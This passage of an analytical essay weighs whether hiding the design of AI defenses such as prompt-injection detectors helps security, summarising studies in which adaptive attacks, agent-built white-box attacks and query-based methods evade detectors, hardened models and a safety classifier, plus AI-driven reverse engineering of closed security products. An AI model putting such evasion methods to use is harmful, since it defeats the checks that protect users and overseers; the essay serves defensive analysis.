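Swire treats help to attackers and help to defenders as separate quantities. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (2002), in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, argued that under ideal conditions they are the same. Both sides look for the same flaws, so anything that makes flaws easier or harder to find affects both equally.

His argument starts from a pattern in software testing, where engineers have to test a large system for at least about 100,000 hours to make it run that long between failures. Suppose flaw *i* causes a failure with a small probability *E*ᵢ in each random test. The chance that testers have not found it after *t* tests is about e^(−*E*ᵢ*t*). The less often a flaw causes failures, the longer it therefore tends to survive testing.

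To get the failure rate of the whole system, Anderson adds up the contributions of the flaws that remain. He uses an argument from statistical mechanics to show that in a large, well-tested system the flaws with failure rate *r* have a density of about *K*/*r*, where *K* is a constant that reflects the initial quality of the code. This means there are about as many flaws with rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 as between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Each flaw contributes its rate *r*, multiplied by the chance e^(−*rt*) that it has survived testing. The total is

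*E* ≈ ∫ *r* · (*K*/*r*) · e^(−*rt*) d*r* = *K* ∫ e^(−*rt*) d*r* = *K*/*t*.

The chance that the next test finds a flaw therefore falls in proportion to the testing already done.

If hiding the source code makes flaws λ times harder for only attackers to find, their chance of success per test falls to *K*/(λ*t*). If it also makes flaws λ times harder for testers to find, their *t* tests do only as much good as *t*/λ tests with the source code. An attacker with the source code would then have a λ*K*/*t* chance of success per test. Hiding the code from the attacker divides that chance by λ, which brings it back to *K*/*t*.

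As a numerical example, suppose *K* is 1, each test takes an hour, the testers work for 10,000 hours, and λ is 10.

| Who can read the code | Testing done, in hours with full access | Attacker's average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Neither | 1,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Testers only | 10,000 hours | 100,000 hours |
| Attackers only, after a leak | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |

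A vendor that hides its code hopes for the situation in the third row, where its own staff can read the code but attackers cannot. Anderson doubted that commercial software stays in that situation. A few dozen employees may test a product with full access for a year, but tens of thousands of outside users then test it without access, and their effort soon outweighs the employees' work even if λ is 100. A maker of AI detectors with a strong internal team and few outside testers might come closer to the situation in the third row.

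The formula also gives a break-even point. Publishing the code gives up the factor λ but may attract more testers. In the numerical example, the vendor gains from publication only if total testing rises above 100,000 hours, ten times what its own staff did. The case for openness therefore depends on whether outsiders do enough testing to reach that total, which can't be calculated from the formula.

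Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, complained that some readers had taken the result to mean that open systems are no better than closed ones in practice. He meant it to direct attention to the ways real systems depart from the ideal, and his original paper describes several:

- **Timing.** When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can search open code for places where it applies. Checking a closed product takes longer, which gives its vendor time if the vendor uses it.
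- **Slow repair.** IBM typically fixed mainframe flaws the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's group once gave a vendor nine months before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all nine arguing about which department was to blame.
- **Repair costs.** Testers who can read the code report more flaws early on, and the vendor's staff must fix them. Anderson thought that avoiding this cost could be a rational reason to stay closed.
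- **Uneven attention.** Volunteers tend to fix what annoys them, and may neglect an obscure component that a hostile government studies closely.
- **Free riding.** Users who benefit from each other's testing tend to do too little of it.
- **Rare flaws.** Large numbers of rare flaws favor the attacker.

Anderson illustrates the problem of rare flaws with a system that has a million of them, each causing a failure once in a billion hours. An attacker will find one after about 1,000 hours of testing. A defender who has already tested for a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of having found that flaw. This problem is probably severe for detectors, because people can word the same malicious instruction in a huge number of ways.

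Anderson's formula also assumes that developers remove each flaw when they find it and do not introduce new ones. This assumption fits a gateway's permission checks fairly well but fits a detector or a hardened model poorly, because retraining repairs flaws less reliably. More testing therefore improves detectors and hardened models less than *K*/*t* predicts, whether insiders or outsiders do it.

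### Who bothers to look?

Anderson takes the amount of testing as given, but people choose what to examine. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models that choice as a game. Honest and malicious searchers each pick a system to study. The first to find a flaw wins, and then reports it if honest or exploits it if malicious. Examining a closed system reduces a searcher's payoff, while examining an open one does not. Both groups have the same distribution of skill, but malicious searchers usually stand to gain more.

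Suppose a flaw is worth $100,000 to a thief and $5,000 to an honest researcher, and a closed detector costs $20,000 to examine. The researcher will not examine it. The thief will if the lack of competition raises the chance of finding the flaw first by more than 20 percentage points, because that increase is worth more than $20,000. In this case, secrecy deters the people who would report the flaw but not all of those who would exploit it.

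Park and Park prove that, with enough searchers looking for a flaw, a malicious one is more likely to find it first if the system is closed than if it is open. Their calculations assume that one searcher in five is malicious. The upper limit on the average number of searchers needed ranges from 6 to 4,303, depending on the other assumptions. It is highest when honest searchers' rewards are nearly as large as malicious searchers' rewards, the closed system is expensive to examine, and skills vary widely.

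A closed system can still be safer in this model if examining it costs enough. With two searchers, the proof requires a flaw to be worth at least twice what it costs to examine the closed system. In the example, if that cost rose above $50,000, the thief might prefer the open system even with a rival there. The result for large numbers of searchers can also fail if each of them pays a small cost to examine the open system, though Park and Park expect it to hold at realistic numbers.

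The game models who finds a flaw first but not what happens afterward. Attracting honest searchers helps a detector less than a gateway, because a detector is harder to repair. The game also assumes that access is equally hard for honest and malicious searchers. The proof therefore doesn't cover a vendor that pays selected researchers to examine a hidden detector, since this makes access easier only for honest searchers.

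### Pavlovic's case for obscurity

In *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011), the computer scientist Dusko Pavlovic disputes Kerckhoffs's principle. Modern cryptographers assume that attackers have limited computing power but will discover any practical attack that exists. Pavlovic sees no reason to assume limits on attackers' computing power but not on their ability to devise attacks. If an attack is hard to devise, that difficulty protects the system even when the attack would be easy to run.

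Pavlovic explains the disagreement in terms of card games. A poker player hides both a hand of cards and a style of play. Kerckhoffs's principle lets defenders hide only the cards, which correspond to the key. Pavlovic argues that defenders can improve their odds by also hiding their methods and studying those of their opponents. He gives the example of a childproof lock, which has no key and works only because toddlers don't understand the mechanism. DVD copy protection was similar. Each disc had to contain the key that unlocked it, so the protection depended on hiding where the key was. This worked against most DVD owners, though not against experts.

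The DVD example also shows how quickly such protection can fail. Once an expert had written software to copy discs, other people could use it without understanding how it worked. Similarly, even if most attackers can't work out how to evade a detector, that helps little if one capable attacker shares a message that gets past it.

In his more original proposal, Pavlovic assumes that attackers can get a system's code, because reverse engineering is usually feasible. Security then depends on how hard it is to get from the code to an attack, not on hiding the design. He defines the distance from a system *S* to an attack *A* as, roughly, the number of steps needed to run the shortest program that produces *A* when given *S*. A system is "logically secure" if this distance is large for every attack on it. Ideally the distance in the other direction is small, so that a defender who sees an attack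 can easily derive a better system.

Pavlovic shows how this differs from ordinary cryptographic security by imagining a system that nobody could break without also proving that P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. An attack may well exist and might even run quickly, but finding it would be nearly as hard as proving the theorem. There is a $1 million prize for that proof, so the system could safely guard a bank account holding $1 million.

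Nobody has shown that any detector has this property, and Pavlovic offers no method for building one that does. The protection he describes also weakens as attackers become better programmers. Park and Park note that AI tools have made finding vulnerabilities much faster and opened the work to more people, which reduces the value of any defense that relies on attacks being hard to devise.

His advice to study the enemy is easier to apply. In a simple territorial game, Pavlovic compares a defender who only repels attacks with one who gives up some ground to observe the attacker's moves. The second defender wins in the long run if it has enough ground to spare and the attacker keeps moving into it. A vendor that hosts its detector can similarly observe attacks and adapt, but it learns nothing from attackers who practice on their own copies.

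### How many queries does an attacker need?

How long a hosted detector can keep its secrets depends partly on what its answers reveal. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, give a formula for the smallest number of queries that could be enough:

*N* ≥ log₂(1/ε) / *I*.

Here *N* is the number of queries, and ε is the probability of failure that the attacker will tolerate. The attacker wants to learn some hidden fact, *T*, and sees a signal, *Z*, after each query. The quantity *I* is the mutual information between *Z* and *T*, the average number of bits by which one signal reduces the attacker's uncertainty about *T*. One bit halves a list of equally likely possibilities.

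Suppose a detector uses one of 256 equally likely secret settings, and an attacker wants to identify it with a 1% chance of failure. Then ε is 0.01, and log₂(100) is about 6.64. The attacker needs at least 7 queries if each answer leaks 1 bit, and at least 665 if each leaks 0.01 bit. Cutting the leak to a hundredth therefore makes the attack about a hundred times longer, while cutting the chance of failure to a hundredth, from 1% to 0.01%, only doubles the number of queries.

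The result is a lower limit on the number of questions an attacker needs. Even with perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions, an attacker needs eight to be sure of picking out one setting from 256. One who repeats uninformative questions could need thousands.

The paper's limit also holds only if the hidden fact stays the same throughout, no query leaks more than *I*, and the attacker has no other source of information. An attacker who has studied a similar public detector may need fewer queries, or none. The derivation requires a hidden fact with many possible values, at least 211 equally likely ones when ε is 0.01. Kaneko and Baldwin also apply the formula to yes-or-no facts, but it cannot hold for them in general, because a single answer that leaks one bit settles a yes-or-no question.

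Kaneko and Baldwin compared the formula with attacks on seven language models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1. The attackers tried to extract hidden instructions, jailbreak the models, or recover text that the models had supposedly forgotten, using at most 2,000 queries. They needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the models' answers, about a hundred when they also saw the probability of each word fragment, and a few dozen when they saw the model's full reasoning. For attacks that adapted to feedback, the number of queries was close to inversely proportional to the estimated leak, but attacks that ignored the feedback showed no such pattern.

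These tests support the proportionality better than they support the exact minimum. The researchers used estimates that tend to understate the leak, which makes the calculated minimum too high. A vendor that wants a safe limit on queries needs an estimate that tends to overstate the leak.

A limit on queries also has to cover attackers who cooperate. If each answer reveals 0.01 bit, a cap of 20 queries a day would delay an attacker with a single account for at least 34 days. Attackers who pool results from 34 accounts could make as many queries in one day.

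### When secrecy pays

In the models, the case for secrecy is clearest when attackers cannot copy the defense, can try it only a few times, and learn little from each attempt. The vendor's own testers should have full access and do more good than the outsiders whom publication would attract, and the vendor should be able to change the hidden part faster than attackers can work it out. A hosted detector could meet these conditions if it returns no scores to strangers, limits queries across groups of accounts, and changes in ways that make old findings useless. In Park and Park's model, examining the defense should also take malicious searchers more effort than it is worth to them, since a smaller obstacle may discourage mainly the honest ones.

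Secrecy does little to protect a detector that attackers can run on their own machines. Swire's model counts against secrecy here because attackers can make unlimited attempts, and Kaneko and Baldwin's limit on queries doesn't help because attackers don't need to query the vendor's service. Even Pavlovic assumes that attackers can recover the code. Secrecy is also a poor choice when a hosted service gives detailed verdicts to anyone who opens an account, when many customers share one setup that rarely changes, or when hiding the design hampers testers as much as attackers.

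The models give different results when secrecy slows attackers down without stopping them. In Swire's model, the delay helps if the defender changes the defense in the meantime. In Anderson's, it doesn't help if secrecy slows testers just as much, and in Park and Park's, it can do harm by leaving the search for weaknesses to criminals. Which model fits a particular detector depends largely on how much faster an attacker works with access to the design, which Anderson calls λ.

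## How much does knowing a defense help an attacker in experiments?

Researchers could measure Anderson's λ by having equally skilled attackers target the same defense and showing its design to only half of them. Few experiments on AI defenses come close to this. Most test whether a defense survives a determined attacker at all, and they change the attacker's knowledge, feedback and effort at the same time. They still give some idea of how much hiding a design helps the defender.

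### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 recent defenses. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Eleven of the defenses were public techniques or models, and the twelfth was Model Armor, a proprietary detector from Google. They included protective instructions added to the model's input, hardened models, detectors, and two designs that rely on a secret, one of which uses a hidden test string like the one described earlier. Most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against Meta's hardened model SecAlign, the success rate was 2% on a static test and 96% with adaptive attacks.

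This jump came from the attacker adapting to each defense with a large computing budget. It doesn't measure the effect of publication, because each defense was equally public in both tests (or equally secret, for Model Armor). Nasr and colleagues allowed the large budget on purpose because they wanted to know whether each defense works, not how hard it is to break.

Many of the attacks also did not need access to the defense's internals. In the tests on agents, the attacking software submitted a planted text and observed how the agent behaved. If there was a detector, the software also received its verdict and confidence score. It could make up to 800 queries per case, but the median for successful attacks ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defense. Only one of the 12 defenses, a protective prompt against jailbreaks called RPO, also faced a white-box attack. That attack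 succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for an attack that used only the model's outputs and word probabilities.

Publishing the defense may have helped the attacker. In one set of tests, the attacking model received the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense. The researchers report no comparison test without that section, so it is unclear how much it helped, if at all.

The group also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and didn't tell contestants which defenses they might face. People and software both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defense. For every combination, at least one person succeeded, while the software succeeded on 69% of them. The comparison favors the people, since up to several hundred of them tried each combination and the software had a single run.

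The contest gives only a rough idea of how much an undisclosed defense slows people down. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of attempts succeeded without a defense and 0.4% with one called MELON. But for GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, the rate rose from 1.9% to 2.4%, and against several models attackers succeeded more often with Meta's Prompt Guard 2 than without it. A detector is unlikely to help attackers, so these figures probably reflect differences in who tried which challenge and how much practice they had.

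Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks. Their results therefore apply to defenses that depend on a model's judgment.

### One defense attacked with and without its design

One comparison in the study varies what the attacker knows. MELON looks for planted instructions by running the agent a second time with a different, harmless request. If the agent takes the same actions again, they probably came from the material it read, not the user. The design assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the second run.

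In one experiment, the defense MELON protected an agent built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model. Attack software that had no information about MELON succeeded in 76% of cases, and the same kind of attack succeeded every time without any defense. When the researchers simulated an attacker with full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, the success rate rose to 95%. Most of MELON's protection therefore depended on secrecy, but the agent was poorly protected even with it, since MELON stopped only about 24% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about it and 5% when the attacker did.

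This result comes from a single comparison on one model. The test set had 80 cases, and if both runs used all of them, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 30 percentage points, given sampling error alone. The researchers also note that their software's results vary a lot from run to run. MELON also benefits unusually from secrecy, because it relies on one trick that an attacker can plan around. Reading about an ordinary detector may help an attacker less, since the description doesn't reveal which messages the detector will miss.

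### Closed detectors among open ones

Another way to test whether secrecy helps is to compare closed products with open ones. Nasr and colleagues tested Model Armor, a closed product, alongside three public detectors. The table shows how often the attack software succeeded against agents built on two models, and the median number of queries it made before its first success.

| Detector | Availability | Success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries | Success, GPT-5 Mini | Median queries |
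|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Prompt Guard | Public | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Protect AI | Public | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| Model Armor | Proprietary | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| PIGuard | Public | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |

Model Armor did better than two of the public detectors on GPT-5 Mini, but PIGuard, the third, held up best on both models. With PIGuard in place, however, the Gemini agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a detector and 59% with Model Armor. The medians leave out cases in which the software never succeeded, so they understate the effort needed to attack the stronger defenses.

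The study also provides an outside check on Meta's claim that Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues tested Prompt Guard on part of the same benchmark, using one fixed attack. It lowered the attack's success rate from 30% to 26% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and left it at 35% on Llama 3.3 70B. Both effects are much smaller than the one Meta reported, though the models and settings differed.

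In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) compared five open detectors with Microsoft's closed service, Azure Prompt Shield. The researchers, from Lancaster University and the security company Mindgard, used 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks and assumed no limit on queries. Azure returned only a label, while the open detectors also gave confidence values.

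The researchers applied 12 simple alterations that did not use the detector's output, and eight algorithms that used the output to decide what to change. The table gives the share of prompt injections that each detector labeled harmless, averaged over the methods in each group. It leaves out the fifth open detector, from NVIDIA, which they tested only on jailbreaks.

| Detector | Availability | Missed before alteration | Missed after simple alterations | Missed after algorithmic attacks |
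|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil | Open | 1% | 88% | 15% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | Open | 62% | 77% | 95% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | Closed | 41% | 72% | 63% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | Open | Under 1% | 70% | 3% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | Open | 16% | 20% | 68% |

On prompt injections, Azure, the closed product, ranked third of five against both kinds of attack. It had missed 41% of the injections before anyone altered them, so much of its apparent weakness has little to do with the attacks. It did better on jailbreaks, with the second-lowest evasion rate for both kinds of attack. Azure was therefore not reliably harder to evade than the open products.

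These figures describe the products of that time. The tests used Meta's first Prompt Guard, which Prompt Guard 2 has since replaced, and Microsoft can change its service at any time. Comparing products also can't isolate the effect of secrecy, because they differ in training data, size and alarm threshold. A good result for Microsoft's closed detector might come from better training or from Microsoft's decision not to publish it.

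Hackett and colleagues also tested whether an open detector helps an attacker defeat a closed one. They repeated the eight algorithmic attacks on Azure, guided by confidence values from the second version of Protect AI's detector. On prompt injections, the change in success rate ranged from a drop of 0.6 percentage points to a rise of 10.3, and the average rose from about 64% to 70%. On jailbreaks, it ranged from a drop of 2.6 points to a rise of 3.8, which is between two fewer successes and three more out of only 78 jailbreaks. The paper reports these as relative changes of up to 33%, which makes the help look greater than it was.

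A vendor's closed detector may therefore still be slightly easier to evade for attackers who practice on someone else's. However, the attackers in this test could query Azure freely. Attackers who could send only a handful of messages before being noticed might gain much more from practicing privately. The test had only one closed target, and Hackett and colleagues call for more rigorous checks that the altered texts would still work on the model behind the detector.

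### White-box attacks improved by AI agents

A model's weights give an attacker more than documentation does. An attacker with the weights can calculate how changing the input would affect the output, instead of relying on trial and error. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers from institutions including the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and Imperial College London used AI agents to search for stronger attacks of this kind. The agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, started with 33 existing methods and wrote and tested new ones, largely without human help.

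One target was the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The attacks tried to make it label requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as harmless. On 40 requests that the agents had not seen, the best earlier method succeeded 19 times (48%), while the best methods from two independent runs of the agents succeeded 75% and 80% of the time. Each attack could use up to 3 × 10¹⁷ calculations, which would take about 12 minutes on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. A success meant only that the safeguard model mislabeled the request, not that another model answered it.

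The other target was the 70-billion-parameter version of SecAlign. The attacker had to make the model output one particular word in response to 50 different instructions. The agents' best method succeeded every time, while the best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time. The agents developed their method on unrelated open models, without using SecAlign. Running it against SecAlign does require SecAlign's weights, so a company that withholds its weights can stop others from running the attack directly on its model, but it can't stop them from developing the attack.

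Both tests were narrow, and the paper doesn't compare these attackers with others who lacked the weights. Nasr and colleagues provide a rough comparison for SecAlign. Their software attacked the same 70-billion-parameter model by querying it and watching the results, and succeeded in 96% of cases with a median of 37 queries. The two tasks differ too much to draw conclusions from the gap between 96% and 100%, but an attacker evidently didn't need the weights to defeat SecAlign.

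The agents depended heavily on earlier research into attacks. On a practice task, Opus 4.6 reduced its error score to 0.12 when it started with the full library of methods, but only to 2.12 when it started with one method and access to the internet. General knowledge about attacking language models may therefore help an attacker more than knowing the design of a particular defense, and a vendor can't keep that general knowledge from attackers by closing its product.

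### Web agents and attackers who know the mechanism

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares attackers who know how a defense works with attackers who don't. The University of Utah benchmark covers agents that operate websites for a user. Some agents see only screenshots, while others also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. The researchers built 360 test pages, based on ten real websites, that contain deceptive pop-ups. An attack succeeded if the agent took a harmful step, such as typing into a false sign-in page or downloading a file, before any defense intervened.

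The non-adaptive attacker knew nothing about the defense and used fixed pages. The adaptive attacker received a plain-language description of how the defense worked, but no code or weights. It could then test up to ten versions of each page and see the defense's feedback. An open model with only 8 billion parameters rewrote the pages, so the attack needed little compute.

Average attack success rose from 78% to 92% against the screenshot agent, across 10 defenses, and from 81% to 92% against the other agent, across 11. The results differed greatly between defenses. Most barely stopped the fixed pages, so better attackers had little left to gain. The table shows the three that did reduce the success of fixed pages.

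| Defense | Agent | Fixed pages | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard (screens screenshots) | Screenshots only | 24% | 78% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshots and page elements | 16% | 81% |
| DeAction (checks each action against the user's task) | Screenshots only | 61% | 88% |
| DeAction | Screenshots and page elements | 70% | 74% |
| In-Context Defense (shows the agent examples of caution) | Screenshots only | 37% | 70% |

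In-Context Defense is missing for the second type of agent because it gave no protection there. DeAction showed a small change on that agent, but it also interrupted 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

Part of the adaptive attacker's gain did not come from evading defenses. Three detectors raised no alarms on the fixed pages, yet success against the agents behind them still rose by about four to seven percentage points, so the revised pages must have been more persuasive to the agents. This effect is far too small to explain SnapGuard's loss of more than 50 points, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of knowing SnapGuard's mechanism from the benefit of seeing its report after each attempt. An attacker who saw ten reports might have worked out much of the mechanism without the description.

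Zhang and colleagues then tried the successful pages, unchanged, on two other agent models behind the same defenses. Average success ranged from 84% to 95%, compared with 97% and 98% on the original agents. Keeping the agent's model secret therefore gave little protection against attackers who could practice on the same defense with a different model. The researchers did not test whether pages developed against one defense also get past another, which would better show how much hiding the defense helps.

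Defenders can also learn from attacks. When the researchers retrained one detector on their fixed attack pages, the attacks' success rate against it fell from about 90% to zero. But the retrained detector also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot agent and 77% for the other agent, up from 1%. Swire's condition that defenders be able to change the defense is harder to meet when the change makes the agent nearly unusable.

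### Memory chips with hidden defenses

The closest thing to a direct test of secrecy comes from computer hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that electrical interference changes bits in neighboring rows, which can let the attacker corrupt data or take control of the machine. Manufacturers build defenses into their products and rely partly on keeping the design of those defenses secret.

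Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses*, asked whether keeping a defense's design secret still helps. The Microsoft researchers set AI agents to work on seven defenses with white-box, gray-box (partial) or black-box access. The agents tried to cause bit flips, to trigger as many protective refresh operations as possible, and to stall the memory controller as much as possible. The last two goals waste the computer's time without corrupting data. The agents achieved all three regardless of how much information the researchers withheld. Saroiu and colleagues concluded that "design secrecy should not be counted as a defense layer".

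Unlike the comparisons between detectors, this experiment varies the attacker's knowledge while keeping the defenses and goals the same. However, all seven defenses were "underprovisioned", with fewer resources than full protection would require. This suits the experiment because each defense has a weakness that secrecy could hide, but it means the result doesn't cover defenses strong enough to withstand an informed attacker. By Kerckhoffs's principle, those defenses don't need secrecy. Black-box agents may also have needed more attempts to achieve the same success. If they needed ten times as many, hiding the design would still cause the kind of delay that can help in Swire's model.

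People were working out hidden memory defenses before AI agents did. In *Phoenix*, Meyer, Jattke and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the undisclosed defenses in DDR5, a recent generation of memory, and found considerably fewer blind spots than in the previous generation. In the abstract of a talk listed as TU Graz's *Rowhammer bit flips a decade later* (2026), Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zurich said that memory was no more secure than ten years earlier and that independent analysis was becoming too expensive for universities. This resembles the problem in Park and Park's model, where secrecy discourages honest searchers first. AI agents could lower the cost of analysis for both researchers and attackers.

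The result from memory chips applies best to detectors that customers install on their own machines, because an attacker can test either a chip or an installed detector in private and see clearly whether an attempt worked. It applies less well to hosted detectors, whose operators can limit queries and update the detector overnight, while a chipmaker can't easily change the defenses in chips it has already sold.

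Hiding a design sometimes defeats AI models. *AttackonCTF* (2026) tested whether language models could find flaws planted in hardware designs for security competitions. The models detected 75% to 83% of them, mainly by comparing each design with its public original. Disguising the designs without changing what they did reduced accuracy to about 15%, and disguising only a tenth of a design cut accuracy by about half. The disguise worked because the models could no longer rely on that comparison. But the models had to find flaws by reading a design. An attacker who can repeatedly test a running defense can also learn from the results, even if the design is disguised.

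### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

A clean measurement of λ would use the same version of the defense, agent, tasks and alarm threshold in every test. The attackers would have the same skill, tools, computing power and number of queries, and would differ only in what they know about the defense. One group might know nothing, another might have the documentation, a third the code, and a fourth both the code and the weights. This is easier with AI attackers than with human ones, because researchers can start identical copies of an attacking agent and give each copy different files.

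The effect of feedback should be tested separately. Within each group, half the attackers would learn only whether an attempt succeeded, and the other half would also see the detector's score. This would separate the effects of the two advantages that Zhang and colleagues gave their adaptive attacker together. A vendor could also use the results to decide whether to focus on hiding the design or on revealing less in each response.

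Experiments should mainly report the effort needed for a first success, since success rates can hide large differences in effort. Suppose attackers who don't know the design succeed in 95% of cases within 800 queries. Knowing the design can then raise the success rate by at most 5 percentage points, even if it cuts the typical attack from 500 queries to 20. Measured by effort, λ is 500/20, or 25. Researchers would also need to count the cases in which an attacker ran out of queries, since dropping them makes a strong defense look easier to break than it is.

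Researchers would have to repeat the procedure on several defenses, including closed products whose vendors agree to show the internals to one group of attackers, because λ could vary between designs. It could be large for a design like MELON, which depends on one trick, and close to 1 for a detector with so many blind spots that an attacker soon finds one by trial and error.

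## How long does a closed defense stay secret, and what else does closing it buy?

Closing a defense can protect its weights and its design, meaning the rules and thresholds that determine what it blocks. If the vendor runs the defense on its own servers, it also controls where attackers practice and can watch each attempt.

A closed defense's design is harder to protect for long than its weights or the vendor's ability to observe attackers. Outsiders have repeatedly worked out closed designs, and AI agents can now help them do in days what used to take experts weeks. Weights stay secret only as long as no copy leaves the vendor's control. The vendor's ability to observe attackers can last longer because it doesn't depend on keeping the design secret from them.

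### Two closed products that outsiders worked out in 2019

Proofpoint, an email security company, used a machine-learning model to score emails for spam, and its filter wrote the scores into the email headers. According to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in a public catalog of software flaws, outsiders could collect these scores, build a copy of the model, and use it to write malicious emails that would get favorable scores.

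Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the flaw's severity at 3.7 out of 10. The company said that the filter did not use the copied score directly to block spam, because it was an intermediate score, and that the company updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also used a newer engine that continuously adjusted its scoring for each recipient, so a copy built from old scores would not match it. Proofpoint was defending its own product, but its account fits Swire's model, in which a leak matters less when the defender changes the defense quickly. Proofpoint also told customers that they could remove the scores from their mail without weakening the filter. The scores were there mainly to show customers how the filter had rated a message, but attackers could see them too.

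Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. On July 18, 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber published a method for getting known malware past it. In Skylight's post, which the AI Incident Database has archived, the researchers wrote that they were not AI experts and had chosen Cylance because it was a leading vendor and they could get the product.

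The CERT Coordination Center's public warning about the flaw, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), reports that the method worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested. Cylance found a rate of 50% in its own tests. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, objected to reports of a "universal" bypass because the method defeated only one component of the product, and only in some circumstances.

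BlackBerry took three days to replace the exposed part of the design. By July 21, it had fixed the scoring that ran on its own servers, and it promised a new version for customers' computers within days. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop Skylight's specific method but thought the model almost certainly had other weaknesses of the same kind. It also warned that Skylight's approach would probably work on other security products that rely on machine learning.

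Neither case shows how long the design stayed secret. The publication dates give only an upper limit, because a criminal who had worked out either design earlier would have had good reason to keep quiet.

### Programs on customers' machines

Vendors usually ship proprietary software as a binary, a file of machine instructions that is hard for people to read. Decompilation, which rebuilds readable source code from a binary, used to be so slow that the labor alone protected the design.

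That protection has weakened a great deal. On October 15, 2026, decomp.dev, a website where hobbyists coordinated the decompilation of video games, announced that it was closing. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the site's administrator wrote that a moderately sized game had once taken several contributors years. Models such as GPT-6 Astra had sped up the work so much that the site could no longer track who was leading which project.

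TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, also from October 2026, says that AI decompilation depends on having something to check the AI's work. In the most popular kind of project, the new source code must compile into exactly the same bytes as the original game, so an agent can test each piece for hours without human help. It adds that many of the recent successes came from finishing projects that volunteers had already spent five or six years on.

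A complete rebuild is still a lot of work. Heumann's *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (2026) describes three months spent on one popular shooter with AI agents and several human helpers. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reported that, after more than 500 billion tokens, 83% of the game's functions matched the original byte for byte.

To understand a detector, an attacker needs much less than a complete rebuild. DAPLab's *SRE-Bench* is closer to that task. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing its 19 programs, which are private so that a model can't recognize the code from its training data. According to Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, the programs are also protected by more than ten techniques that hinder analysis. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), which introduced the benchmark in August, reported that AI agents still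 struggled with binaries. Two months later, *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) quoted OpenAI's results, in which GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the challenges in one attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Security companies have already used AI to analyze closed defensive products. Elze (2026), in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, reports that the security-testing company TrustedSec analyzed five commercial products that protect individual computers. With AI, work that had taken skilled people weeks took days, although people still had to check the results. At SpecterOps, another testing company, Chester (2026), in *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis*, had a language model study Cortex XDR, a Palo Alto Networks product. The model recovered thousands of detection rules and seven machine-learning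 models. Chester confirmed some of the rules by triggering the matching alerts, and wrote that SpecterOps had done the same to every major vendor's product. Both testing companies benefit when customers doubt their existing defenses, but Chester's checks make it hard to dismiss the finding that AI can recover a closed product's detection rules.

None of these products screens text for planted instructions, but a proprietary detector for AI agents is exposed in the same way if customers install it on their own machines, as they can with Check Point's AI Guardrails. The installed copy has to contain everything it needs to classify a message, so decompiling it can reveal how it splits long messages, where it sets the threshold, and what it does when a check fails. An attacker doesn't need to decompile the weights, because they can test messages on a working copy of the file. Chester's language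 model also wrote the software to run the recovered models separately from the product.

A vendor can try to control who gets a copy. Elze considers this weak protection, because defensive products turn up in customer trials, on public file-sharing sites and in badly secured storage. Refusing to sell to researchers slows small laboratories but does little to stop attackers. Park and Park's game has the same imbalance.

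Vendors can use the same AI tools on their own products, and they already have the source code. Elze argues that they still lose time because a fix takes weeks or months to pass through testing, pilots and staged releases, while an attacker can use a discovery within days. A vendor of installed software should probably assume that a capable attacker can learn a new version's design before many customers have replaced that version.

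### What a hosted service gives away

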